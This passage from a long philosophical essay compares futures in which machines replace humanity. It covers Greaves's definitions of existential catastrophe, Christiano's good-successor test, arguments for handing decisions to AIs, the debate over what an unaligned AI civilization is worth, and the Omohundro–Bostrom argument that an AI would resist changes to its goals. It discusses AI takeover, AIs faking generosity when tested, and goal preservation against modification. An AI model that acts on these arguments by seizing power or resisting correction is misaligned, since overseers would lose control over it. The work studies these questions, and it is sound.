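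## The case for classifying by what the successors value

Future B fits all three labels to some degree, because humans are extinct in it, its civilization may fall far short of the best one available, and that civilization grew out of ours. Some writers conclude that no single label suits machine successors as a group. They would judge whether the outcome is a catastrophe by what the successors are like and what they do with the galaxy.

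### From extinction to lost value

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves reaches a version of this view by testing successive definitions of "existential catastrophe". She finds two faults with the first, the extinction of the human species. First, humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. Second, the definition is about the species itself, but she thinks human extinction would be such a large loss because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to raise living standards and perhaps settle space. If an AI with the same two features replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, one that gives humans no extra weight for being human.

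If the definition instead referred to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", where "sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad, people who left a ruined Earth for comfortable settlements elsewhere would count as extinct. If it didn't mention a location, the end of all life from Earth would not count as extinction as long as aliens survived somewhere. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". By this definition, future A is extinction, while B and D are not.

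The definition still misses many cases that worry people. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever, or a dictatorship might use advanced technology to keep most people miserable. Neither future involves extinction, and nor does future C. Asking whether the successors are sentient can also mislead. In a footnote, Greaves points out that an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

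Greaves therefore turns from who survives to how much value the future loses. Let *N* be the expected value of the future as things stand, which is the average value of all the ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities. Let *C* be its expected value if some event happens, and *X* its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

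*N* − *C* > *α*(*N* − *X*),

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose *X* is 0 and *N* is 100, and that a machine takeover has a 70% chance of leading to a worthless civilization and a 30% chance of leading to one worth 150. Then *C* is 45, and the takeover destroys 55% of the expected value. It is a catastrophe if *α* is 50% but not if *α* is 90%. If the chance of the good civilization were 80%, *C* would be 120, and the takeover would not be a loss. If the AI destroyed alien civilizations, as the one in Soares's parable does, *C* could be negative.

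### What can be known on the day of a takeover

"Loss of value" can mean the value the future actually loses or the value we should expect it to lose. Suppose an AI seizes power. If a catastrophe requires an actual loss, nobody can be sure right after the takeover that one has occurred, because the AI might later collapse or come to care about something worthwhile. If a catastrophe requires only a loss of expected value, the takeover can be one as soon as it happens.

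Greaves illustrates the difference with a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. On the first definition, its rise to power is very probably a catastrophe, while on the second it is a catastrophe even if the regime later falls. The fall would then be a separate event, which Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt would call an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

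She prefers the second definition and argues that "potential", the term Ord uses, makes sense only if it means roughly the same thing. If humanity's potential were the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it. Even a paperclip AI would leave the best possible future as good as before, provided it had a one-in-a-billion chance of changing its goals.

An event can also be bad news without being a catastrophe. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and the public still hopes to overthrow it. If people find out, their expectations collapse, but the disaster happened when the dictators took over. Greaves handles such cases with "counterfactual imaging", which adjusts probabilities by asking what would follow if an event were to happen, instead of what one would infer on learning that it had. Finding out about the lock-in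 doesn't cause it, so the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

This affects future D. Suppose people hand the world to machines that all the evidence suggests are conscious, but the machines in fact feel nothing. If we describe the event as "a handover to these machines", it doesn't reduce expected value much on the evidence people have. If we add that the machines feel nothing, it could be among the worst events in history. So even on the day of the handover, the verdict can depend on how much of the truth the description includes.

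Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. The torture might reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but the future after the sadist's death is as good as before. She finds the case unrealistic and excludes it to keep attention on more likely dangers. A scheme that recorded the amount of value and its duration separately could include such a case without confusion.

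### Being a moral patient and wanting good things

Greaves's footnote about an unconscious AI that creates happy beings relies on a distinction that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2018. An AI may be a moral patient, meaning its welfare matters for its own sake. It may also have preferences whose satisfaction we would regard as good. Christiano thinks the second property matters most for the long-run future.

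An AI can have either property without the other. A conscious AI that loved making paperclips would be a moral patient, and it would be wrong to torture it, but a galaxy arranged as it wanted might contain little of value besides its own pleasure. Greaves's unconscious AI has good preferences but no welfare. The AI in future A has neither property, while the machines in future B are moral patients whose preferences produce many good things, at least after the killing ends.

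Christiano worries that compassionate people will start from the claim that we should care about the welfare of AI and end up believing that we should be happy with whatever AI chooses to do. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) likewise treats creating dangerous unaligned systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration as separate dangers. Christiano also thinks people who compare AI to children might just as accurately compare it to corporations. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximizing some strange equivalent of profit. If it were also better than humans at seeming human, anyone who objected might look like a monster.

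The same distinction helps clarify Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In his post for Convergence Analysis on wording the definition, Michael Aird suggests that it concerns the potential that humanity "(or its 'descendants') has to cause morally valuable outcomes". The word "cause" matters because an agent can cause good outcomes in lives other than its own. Aird still keeps Ord's shorter wording because the longer one sounds odder and has less emotional force.

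### Testing a successor before handing over

Christiano doesn't think that every unaligned AI would be a bad successor. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and one judges by expected value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI, which is a demanding standard. (He is mainly thinking about what happens to the other stars and galaxies, not to people on Earth.)

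To show that good successors are possible, Christiano describes a method that he admits is implausible. Humans would simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and let them take over. These successors would run on computers, so they could think much faster than us and would be safe from ecological disaster. If every civilization in the universe did this, each would give up its own home and gain another inside some other civilization's simulation. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

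Less generous civilizations could exploit the arrangement by accepting a new home and keeping the old one. Christiano proposes testing the candidates first and handing over only to those that would themselves hand over to a simulated civilization rather than risk extinction. Instead of simulating a whole world up to that decision, humans might be able to study many individuals and small groups making similar choices, although the candidates would need to believe that their surroundings were real. If only one civilization in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as much effort.

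The test also gives civilizations a selfish reason to be generous, because any of them might be being tested in a simulation. But the same incentive would encourage them to fake generosity, and Christiano acknowledges that his argument depends on whether they could do so undetected. The test is also narrow, because a civilization could be scrupulously fair to strangers and still fill its galaxies with something worthless. The machines in future B would probably fail because they took the Earth by force, even though what they built afterwards was good.

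Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, because people could then keep thinking about what kinds of life are worth creating and still choose machine successors later. Handing control to an independent successor may be irreversible, so a mistake about its values could last forever. He considers building a good successor a plausible backup plan if alignment proves too difficult.

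### Handing over to machines that reason about ethics

Keeping options open is useful only if somebody eventually chooses well, and Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts that humans would. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that pursue whatever is morally best and revise their views in response to good arguments. The essay is a personal guest post by a blogger who was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought.

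Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes three kinds of world. In an optimal world, the right values guide everything. In a compromise world, influence over the future is divided among reasonable moral views, perhaps through something like a parliament in which each view has votes. In an unguided world, nobody aims at any particular set of moral values, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world would have less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. If so, an unguided world would have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one, even with humans in charge.

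The essay sets strict conditions for a handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. They should be excellent at philosophy, have coherent preferences, be intelligent enough for the decisions they face, and be willing to change their values when given good reasons. They should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. The result would be a version of future D in which the machines continued to question whether they were right.

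Bentham's Bulldog compares the arrangement to representative democracy, in which voters also let others decide for them. The comparison is incomplete, because voters can remove a government but might not be able to remove a superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog responds to worries about disenfranchisement by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, so permanent human rule could exclude far more beings than a handover would. The essay also suggests that humans could keep the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the cosmos.

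It seems harder to establish that the AIs are good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. This might identify systems that argue brilliantly, but philosophers disagree about many of the questions the AIs would have to settle. If an excellent AI reached a conclusion that most philosophers rejected, they would have to decide whether they or the AI were mistaken. Bentham's Bulldog expects future work on training and testing AIs to help, and the essay's case depends heavily on that work succeeding.

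### Three questions in place of one label

A classification based on these ideas would sort civilizations by who holds power, how much value the civilization realizes, and how long these conditions last. The first criterion should include how the rulers gained power, because otherwise B and D could look identical.

| Future | Who holds power, and how they got it | What value results | How lasting it is |
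|---|---|---|---|
| A: worthless goal, no consciousness | An AI, by killing everyone | None, or less than none if it harms others in space | As lasting as the AI's goal |
| B: conquest by conscious machines | Conscious machines, by killing everyone | Potentially a great deal, though perhaps far below the best possible | Depends on whether later machines keep a similar outlook |
| C: powerless humans | Machines, by force or gradual displacement | Human lives may go well, but most of the value depends on the machines | Humans never regain influence, though the machines' values may change |
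| D: voluntary handover | Machines, by consent | High if the machines live well or create others who do; possibly none if they feel nothing | Depends on whether the machines keep or improve their values |
| E: split or collapse | Machines at first, then rival lineages or nobody | Varies with time and between lineages | The original order doesn't last |

The value column should compare each future with both painless extinction and the best future that was available, since the two comparisons can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose humanity's future had an expected value of 100, the best possible future was worth 10,000, and the machines in B achieve 120. By Greaves's definition, their takeover isn't an existential catastrophe. By Bentham's Bulldog's standard, it wastes almost 99% of the possible value, although the expected human future would have wasted slightly more.

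The table leaves out some of what the older labels recorded. It doesn't show whether a civilization inherited our culture, which was the best reason for calling B a continuation, and it mentions human survival only when describing who rules. Historians might want columns for both. The three questions seem more useful for people deciding which futures to work towards, since a different answer to any of them could change what those people should do.

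### Whose ethics fills in the value column

People with different ethical views will fill in the value column differently, as they would in any scheme that includes values. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, which concerns how good it is to create new lives. Totalists think the best future is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists think that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Totalists might consider a galaxy with enormous numbers of barely happy machines close to ideal, while critical-level theorists might consider it bad, even if both groups knew every fact about it.

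Using human preferences as the standard wouldn't help much. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Whose interests we count also affects practical conclusions. According to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, alignment research clearly helps if the goal is to benefit people alive today or preserve the human species, but its value is very uncertain for a total utilitarian.

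Even Greaves's formula works only if premature extinction would be very bad. Suppose someone expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, so that *N* is −100 and *X* is 0. With *α* at 90%, the right-hand side of the formula is −90. Any event that changes nothing makes the left-hand side 0, which is greater than −90, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that people who don't think extinction is enormously bad would need a different benchmark.

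She also doubts that a purely factual definition would do better. Under a definition that includes ethics, people can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but will disagree about which events qualify. Removing the ethics would let them agree on which events qualify, but they would then disagree about how bad those events are.

But some entries in the table are less controversial than others. People can agree about who holds power in B without agreeing about anything in the value column, and future A scores very low under most ethical theories. Where theories conflict, the table can have a separate entry for each. This is untidy, but it shows readers which assumption produced each verdict.

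### Hiding a massacre inside a total

Greaves considers classifying events by the harm involved in the events themselves, but rejects this because most of the loss from an existential catastrophe is spread across the rest of the future. Her reason is good, but it means that the value-based approach can give little weight to the deaths of everyone now alive. If the future would otherwise have contained eight trillion people, the eight billion alive today are only 0.1% of them.

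In some versions of future B, the deaths wouldn't change the classification. Suppose the expected value of the future was 100 before the conquest and is 250 afterwards, even counting the killing. The gain of 150 is larger than the original 100, so the conquest meets Greaves's definition of an existential eucatastrophe. Anyone who heard only that label would think something wonderful had happened and wouldn't know that every human had been murdered.

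A defender can reply that judging an outcome is different from judging the act that led to it. If a surgeon murdered one healthy man and used his organs to save five patients, more people would be alive as a result, but few of us would call the murder permissible. Similarly, one could admire the civilization in B and still think its founders had no right to create it.

That reply works for readers who keep the two judgments apart, but people often treat a good label as permission. Recording how the machines gained power at least shows readers that there was killing. It doesn't determine how much the killing should count against the value that followed. Anyone who thinks no later civilization could justify the killing will need a separate moral rule that no entry in the value column can override.

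## How much a misaligned AI's civilization would be worth

Judging the value of a misaligned AI's civilization requires a forecast as well as a moral theory, because the answer depends on what the machines would feel, want and build. Many writers on AI risk assume the value would be close to zero, as in future A. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that this is far from obvious, at least for total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare and don't mind whose it is. In the discussion that followed, he estimated a more than 30% chance that alignment research does harm by total utilitarian standards. Most of his argument and most of the replies concern factual questions, but some of the disagreement is about ethics.

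### Whether the machines would feel anything

Hedonistic utilitarians count only pleasure and pain, so for them the civilization's worth depends heavily on whether the machines are conscious. This is a factual question, though nobody knows how to answer it.

Barnett thinks that sophisticated machines would probably be conscious, even if their goals were strange. A person can enjoy owning an expensive watch, and an AI might enjoy making paperclips. Its enjoyment would have value even though the paperclips were worthless. So we can't infer that a civilization has no value just because its goals seem arbitrary to us.

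Barnett's evidence comes partly from evolution. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lineages, it might be a common result of building a complex mind. Barnett also points out that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of something when it broadcasts that information to many specialized processes at once, which a computer could presumably do too.

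The octopus argument shows, at most, that evolution produced consciousness more than once in animals. It assumes that octopuses are conscious, and even if they are, they are animals with nerve cells and vulnerable bodies, like humans.

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that pleasure and pain may solve a problem that AI doesn't have. An animal has to act and learn with the same brain, and pain helps it do both. In the main method for training current AI, a separate procedure adjusts the network after it has acted. The network never receives its score as an input, so it is unclear when the network could feel rewarded or punished. Shah gave something like this explanation about a 20% chance of being right, but called the number very made-up.

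Consciousness wouldn't guarantee good lives either. Another commenter expected machines to spend far more time producing than consuming, and thought that fear and stress might be useful to intelligent workers. If so, a conscious machine civilization could be worth less than an unconscious one.

Current AI systems provide little evidence either way about machine consciousness. Language models learn from text written by conscious people, so they could describe feelings convincingly without having any. Developers also train them not to claim consciousness, so their denials are equally hard to interpret. John David Pressman, a writer who has built AI agents, points to a finding that models say they are conscious when their tendency to lie is suppressed, and deny it when that tendency is amplified. This might show that the denials don't match how the models represent themselves. But a model could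 represent itself as conscious and be wrong, because nearly every first-person account it learned from came from a human.

Pressman thinks language models are clearly self-aware, but that their capacity for experience is still in doubt. Researchers can learn a lot about self-awareness by studying behaviour. To draw conclusions about experience, they also need a theory of which physical systems have experiences, and existing theories differ on whether a computer could be one of them.

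### What a misaligned AI would want

A machine civilization could also be valuable because of what it chose to create. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to have preferences somewhat like those of humans, because they will learn largely from human data, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. He accepts that an AI could understand these ideas without sharing them, but sees little reason to expect a goal as odd as maximizing paperclips.

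Pressman adds that different AI models tend to develop similar internal representations of the world, even when they are trained on different tasks. This counts against the idea that AI minds will be unimaginably alien. However, Pressman acknowledges that models with similar representations can still have very different goals. A thief and a police officer, for example, have much the same concept of property but different goals.

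The word "unaligned" causes some of the disagreement. Barnett uses it for any AI that doesn't share the preferences of its creator or user. By this standard, most employees are unaligned with their employers, yet they usually cooperate and fit into the surrounding culture. He also assumes that companies would keep training AIs to be helpful and humanlike even if every alignment researcher quit. Shah replied that if such training produced kind AIs, that would count as fairly successful alignment.

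This matters because an AI that kills or overthrows humans is not a typical unaligned AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asks what preferences training would produce in AIs that go on to seize power. Similarly, knowing that most employees are decent doesn't tell us much about the few who would murder the owners and take the company. Barnett's picture fits future C better, because there ordinary, well-behaved AIs might gradually come to run the economy without attacking anyone.

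### Whether humans would do better

Even if an AI civilization created little value, humans might not create much more. Barnett argues that few people are total utilitarians and that many common preferences conflict with total utilitarianism. For example, people want to keep wild places natural, even if the same land could hold data centres running enormous numbers of happy minds. Birth rates are falling, and when people create other conscious beings in large numbers, they often do so for food. Barnett expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

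Shah thought it would still be strange for utilitarians to prefer an AI with unknown values, and illustrated why with a model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans stay in charge, your values get one thousandth of the influence. An AI with a thousand sets chosen at random has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including yours, and even then they would get one thousandth of the influence, so your values' expected share is one in a million.

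The thousandfold difference depends on the AI's values being random. If the AI inherited half of the human sets of values, yours would have a 50% chance of being among its thousand sets, and their expected share would be one in two thousand. Human control would then be only twice as good for your values as AI control. How much AIs would inherit is a factual question.

Barnett replied that new generations of humans also have new values, which is similar to Hanson's argument. Utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago and might not exist five hundred years from now. Shah was less worried about future people because they would share more of our background than AIs would. Barnett also suggested that many kinds of minds might independently want to create many good experiences because the idea is simple, much as different civilizations might build pyramids. Shah thought the idea probably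 appeals to some humans because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AIs might lack.

Greenblatt mainly objected that Barnett paid too much attention to ordinary economic activity. He expects nearly all future value to come from beings who deliberately try to create it. Suppose 1% of all computers run minds designed to have the best possible lives, and each of these computers creates a thousand times as much value as one doing ordinary business. That 1% would supply about 91% of the total value.

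Altruists might also get a larger share of the computing power than they have of the wealth. In Greenblatt's example, people with 10% of the wealth want to do as much good as possible, and the rest want status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, which would let the altruists buy most of the computing power cheaply.

Barnett answered that selfish pleasure counts as much as any other, so an AI that gives itself an intensely happy experience adds as much welfare as one that creates another AI to have the same experience. Greenblatt didn't dispute this moral claim. He objected that selfish beings have little reason to create more minds, and that ten billion humans enjoying themselves would be a very inefficient way to produce welfare. He also expects current training methods to make AIs care about outcomes in the world rather than their own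 experiences. Barnett thinks a huge population of less wealthy AIs could contain more welfare than a small population of rich humans.

They also disagree about moral reflection. Greenblatt cares about what he would value after becoming much smarter and thinking for a very long time, and he expects thoughtful humans to converge on similar conclusions more than AIs would. He guesses that control by other humans would achieve between a twentieth and a fifth of the value he would want, and control by unaligned AI between a hundredth and a twentieth. By these guesses, human control would be five times as valuable at the low ends of the ranges and four times as valuable at the high ends.

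Barnett has less faith in reflection and asks why anyone willing to leave it to future humans should refuse to leave it to AIs. Settling the factual question of whether humans would converge would not settle the ethical question of how much authority their conclusions should have. The same doubt applies to Christiano's reason for keeping humans in control, which is that they could still choose machine successors later. Barnett thinks this option is valuable only if humans would use it well.

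Greenblatt seems right that a small number of determined altruists could matter more than the preferences of typical people. But if 1% of an AI civilization wanted to create excellent lives, that 1% might also supply most of its value. The comparison between human and AI civilizations depends largely on which would have more such altruists, and on whose idea of an excellent life was better.

### Why satisfying a preference isn't enough

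Barnett also considers preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. He suggests that, on this view, it shouldn't matter much whether an AI is conscious. This ethical claim could completely change the verdict on future A, because the AI's preference for paperclips was satisfied with a galaxy of them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects this conclusion in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), where "Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer. He thinks other agents' preferences deserve some weight for their own sake, but that a theory based purely on preferences fails when applied to paperclip maximizers and sadists.

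Under a pure preference theory, a paperclip maximizer's galaxy of paperclips is as good as a galaxy full of friendship, as long as some agent wants it strongly enough. The theory therefore gives no basis for explaining what is wrong with the paperclip galaxy. It might even imply that we should create trillions of minds whose only wish is for hydrogen to exist, since that wish is already satisfied.

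Satisfying a preference also doesn't always benefit the one who has it. In another essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his sister not to suffer. If she is spared and he never hears about it, he has got what he wanted, but his life seems no better. An unconscious AI would always be in a similar position, because it could achieve all its goals without feeling any satisfaction.

Sadistic preferences create a worse problem for the theory. A prisoner's wish to avoid torture is probably stronger than one sadist's wish for it, but the combined preferences of enough sadists could outweigh the prisoner's, even if none of them ever finds out that the torture took place. Defenders of the theory could exclude cruel preferences, but they would then need some standard other than satisfaction to decide which preferences count, and that standard might also exclude an AI's preference for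 paperclips.

We needn't treat agents with pointless goals as enemies, since a liberal society can tolerate pursuits that it doesn't think are worth much. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on making paperclips. They become the most powerful group in the world through hard work and fair trade, and they use most of the galaxies for paperclips while leaving everyone else plenty of room. Carlsmith calls this a "catastrophic waste of potential", but considers it very different from killing people and taking their property.

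*Being nicer than Clippy* points out in a footnote that a sentient AI need not create a world with much sentience. This is a problem for Barnett's comparison with the watch, unless the civilization contains many minds or one capable of enormous pleasure.

Carlsmith is unusually open to treating even unconscious AIs with respect, partly because our concept of consciousness may be confused. He worries that denying moral weight to beings without consciousness might one day look like denying it to beings without phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. If the concept is confused, there might be no clear answer to whether a machine is conscious, and people would have to decide which of its features matter.

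### A successor species or a paperclip maximizer

Pressman argues that it matters a great deal what kind of AI kills us. He thinks a paperclip civilization would be worth nothing, but he distinguishes it from the civilization of a successor species, meaning AIs that grew out of human culture, keep learning and have motivations somewhat like ours. He guesses that their civilization would be worth 70% as much as one that humans built, though creating it by killing everyone would still be an atrocity.

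Pressman imagines a choice between two buttons. The first stands for pausing AI development for 30 years and carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilization. The second stands for building advanced AI and carries a 10% chance that a successor species kills everyone and settles the universe. He would press the second button, but if the AI were a paperclip maximizer instead of a successor species, he would press the first.

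If 580 million survivors of the war lived on Earth for another million years, they would live 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years in total. Pressman compares this with Bostrom's lower estimate of 10³⁴ years of life for a civilization that spreads through space. Even if a successor's life were worth only 1% as much as a human's, the successors' lives would still be worth far more in total.

His numbers don't quite support his choices. If a future without either disaster is worth 100% and a future after the nuclear war is worth almost nothing, button one has an expected value of 85%. The table gives the value of button two under three assumptions about the AI, along with the smallest chance of permanent collapse that would make button two the better choice.

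| Result of an AI takeover | Expected value of button two | Button two is better if the chance of collapse is above |
|---|---|---|
| A successor civilization worth 70% | 97% | 3% |
| A one-in-three chance of such a civilization, otherwise nothing | About 92% | About 8% |
| A worthless paperclip civilization | 90% | 10% |

Button two comes out ahead in every row, even when the AI is a paperclip maximizer. It also kills fewer people in expectation, 10% compared with about 14% for button one. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that a pause has a 15% chance of ending in permanent collapse, not on the assumption that successors would be valuable.

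The value of the successors would matter if the risk were lower or recovery were possible. Suppose the survivors of the war had a 50% chance of rebuilding. The chance of permanent collapse would then be 7.5%, so button two would be better with a successor species and worse with a paperclip maximizer. Pressman says he would choose the same way in both cases. He thinks recovery is unlikely, though, because people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

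The buttons also leave out some dangers, which makes both look better than they are. Building AI under button two wouldn't remove the risk of nuclear war, and AI might still be dangerous after button one's 30-year pause.

Pressman estimates the chance that AI successors would be worth having. He puts the chance that they would be conscious at 80%, that there would be many separate minds at 90%, and that they would care about each other at 99% if they wanted to have fun. To judge whether they would want fun, he asks whether they would get bored (90%), avoid tampering with their own reward signals (80%) and keep learning (90%). Multiplying all six probabilities gives 46%, which he lowers to about one in three because the list is incomplete.

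Pressman then multiplies the chances of failure and gets about one in 2.5 million for a future that keeps nothing of value, meaning one where all six features are missing. But one missing feature might be enough to ruin the future if value is fragile in the way Yudkowsky describes, and Pressman himself estimates a 20% chance that the successors wouldn't be conscious. Multiplying also treats the features as independent, which they probably aren't. He advises readers to take the numbers "seriously but not literally". The larger ones may be useful in that spirit, but the one-in-2.5-million figure is misleading.

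### What would change the estimates

A well-supported theory that computers can't be conscious would make a machine civilization look much worse to hedonists, unless its rulers created conscious beings of some other kind. A theory that counted ordinary AI systems as conscious would help Barnett's case, but he would also need evidence that their experiences were mostly good, especially while they were working.

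Greenblatt would have reason to raise his estimate if AIs that tried to seize power in realistic tests still wanted to create good lives when they believed nobody was watching. Kind behaviour from AIs that had never tried to seize power would be much weaker evidence. Barnett and Pressman should lower theirs if the power-seeking AIs understood human values perfectly but used their freedom to pursue something pointless.

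Evidence about humans also matters. Greenblatt's case for human control would be stronger if very wealthy people with plenty of time to reflect came to care more about strangers and future generations, and broadly agreed on how to help them. If they mostly bought more for themselves, or reflection made them disagree more, Barnett's comparison would be more convincing.

No discovery about consciousness might change a committed preference utilitarian's mind, because a satisfied preference would count with or without consciousness. The sadists are a better test, since anyone who thinks no number of sadists could justify the torture already believes that some preferences shouldn't count.

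## Why a superintelligence might keep its goals indefinitely

Estimates of a machine civilization's value usually assume that its rulers keep the same goals. A paperclip AI that came to value music after ten thousand years would leave a very different galaxy from one that never changed. Future A, the paperclip civilization, is therefore an end state only if its AI keeps its goal. Writers who expect it to do so argue that an intelligent agent would want to protect its goals, and that a machine could protect them far better than any human ruler has.

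*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty. A value lock-in reduces the number of sets of values that could still win out, and afterwards it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside the remaining group. A permanent lock-in lasts until the civilization ends, but one that ends earlier still counts as a lock-in if it lasts for millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

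Ord defines lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. An AI with full access to its own code could rewrite its goals in a second, but it might keep them for a billion years. Ord's definition leaves it unclear whether such goals are locked in, because it doesn't specify who would be trying to change them. Under the newer definition from Finnveden and colleagues, they are locked in because we can predict that they will stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a group that rashly fixes its first guess about the good society from one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

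### The motive

The argument that an AI would protect its goals comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and from Bostrom. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, counts goal protection among several "drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls it "goal-content integrity". Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

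1. An agent has final goals that concern the future, and it chooses the actions it expects to serve them best.
2. What the agent does later depends on the goals it has later, so it will probably do more for its present goals if it still has them.
3. Some of its choices affect its own goals. It might rewrite them, let someone else rewrite them, or build a successor with different ones.
4. It judges these choices as it judges all others, by the goals it has now.
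5. Therefore it will usually regard a change to its final goals as a loss, and it has a reason to prevent one.

Suppose someone offers to alter an AI that wants paperclips so that it wants staples instead. After the change, it would make trillions of staples without regret. But it has to decide before the change, while it still values only paperclips, so it has reason to refuse a future without them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his paper presentation, Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist turns into a book burner. The altered agent would actively work against its original goal.

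The argument assumes only that an AI plans ahead. The AI needn't be attached to its goals or afraid of change. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent drops whenever it learns something relevant. For example, a paperclip AI that ran short of steel would switch to aluminium.

An AI might care more about its goals than about its own survival. Bostrom thinks an AI may not care much about preserving a particular program or machine, because software can copy itself, swap memories and download new skills. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could let someone delete it if a better paperclip maker took over. Over a million years, the civilization might replace every machine with one of a completely different design and still keep the same goal.

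Humans often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests that this is partly because we don't know exactly what our values are. We also sometimes change them knowingly, as when people who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Omohundro expects an AI to become clearer about its goals over time. Its designers may have left its original goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, but an AI that intends to modify itself has a reason to work them out and write them down so that later versions will serve them too.

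### The exceptions

Bostrom allows four circumstances in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals.

- **Social signalling.** If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may get better deals by making promise-keeping one of them, because potential partners will then trust it.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent wants, and it could change its goals to satisfy them or to frustrate them.
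- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion, for example.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a goal takes a lot of memory or processing and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete that part.

In footnotes he adds two more. An agent whose picture of the world changes may need to translate its goals into new concepts. And an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do might adopt goals that are generous to them, since this would be evidence that they had done the same. (He notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had those goals.)

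Omohundro's exceptions overlap with these. In one, an agent might deter potential attackers by showing them that it has added a desire for revenge to its goals, even if taking revenge would leave it worse off. His later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes agents that bargain from a weak position. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that kept part of the old ones if the alternative was destruction.

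Most of these exceptions depend on other agents that can offer or threaten something. An AI that had already taken over the world would have few such agents to deal with, and storage would use little of its resources. But it might have made bargains on the way there. If it really adopted a new goal while it was weak, it would have the same reason to defend that goal after it became strong, so the goal it keeps may not be the one that training gave it.

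Preferences about one's own goals could still matter after a takeover, and they seem more likely in future B, which has a rich civilization, than in future A, which is worthless. Conscious machines with an outlook shaped by human culture might want to become wiser and accept that their values would change as a result. A paperclip AI has no reason to want this. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect permanent goals in future A than in future B.

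### Storing a goal for a billion years

Karnofsky points out in *Weak point in “most important century”* that many emperors and dictators would probably have liked to keep things as they were forever, but none of them could. *AGI and Lock-in* is about whether technology could change that. Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They focus on roughly human-level systems because they don't think their arguments need superintelligence. They also write about institutions that people set up on purpose, such as a world government with AI staff.

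Such an institution would first have to store its goal without losing any of it. Small hardware errors are the easiest threat to handle, because digital information comes in discrete units and a computer can compare copies and repair the ones that differ.

Suppose an AI keeps eleven copies of a file that contains its goal. Between one yearly check and the next, each copy has a 0.001 chance of becoming corrupted. At each check, a program resets all eleven to whatever the majority contain. Assume the worst case, in which the corrupted copies all contain the same mistake. The goal is then lost only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, so the chance is about

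462 × 0.001⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year.

The chance of losing the goal over a billion years is about 4.6 in 10 million. Failures of seven or more copies add almost nothing to that chance. A single copy with no backup would last a thousand years on average.

| Copies | Chance of losing the goal in a year | Chance of losing it within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically certain |
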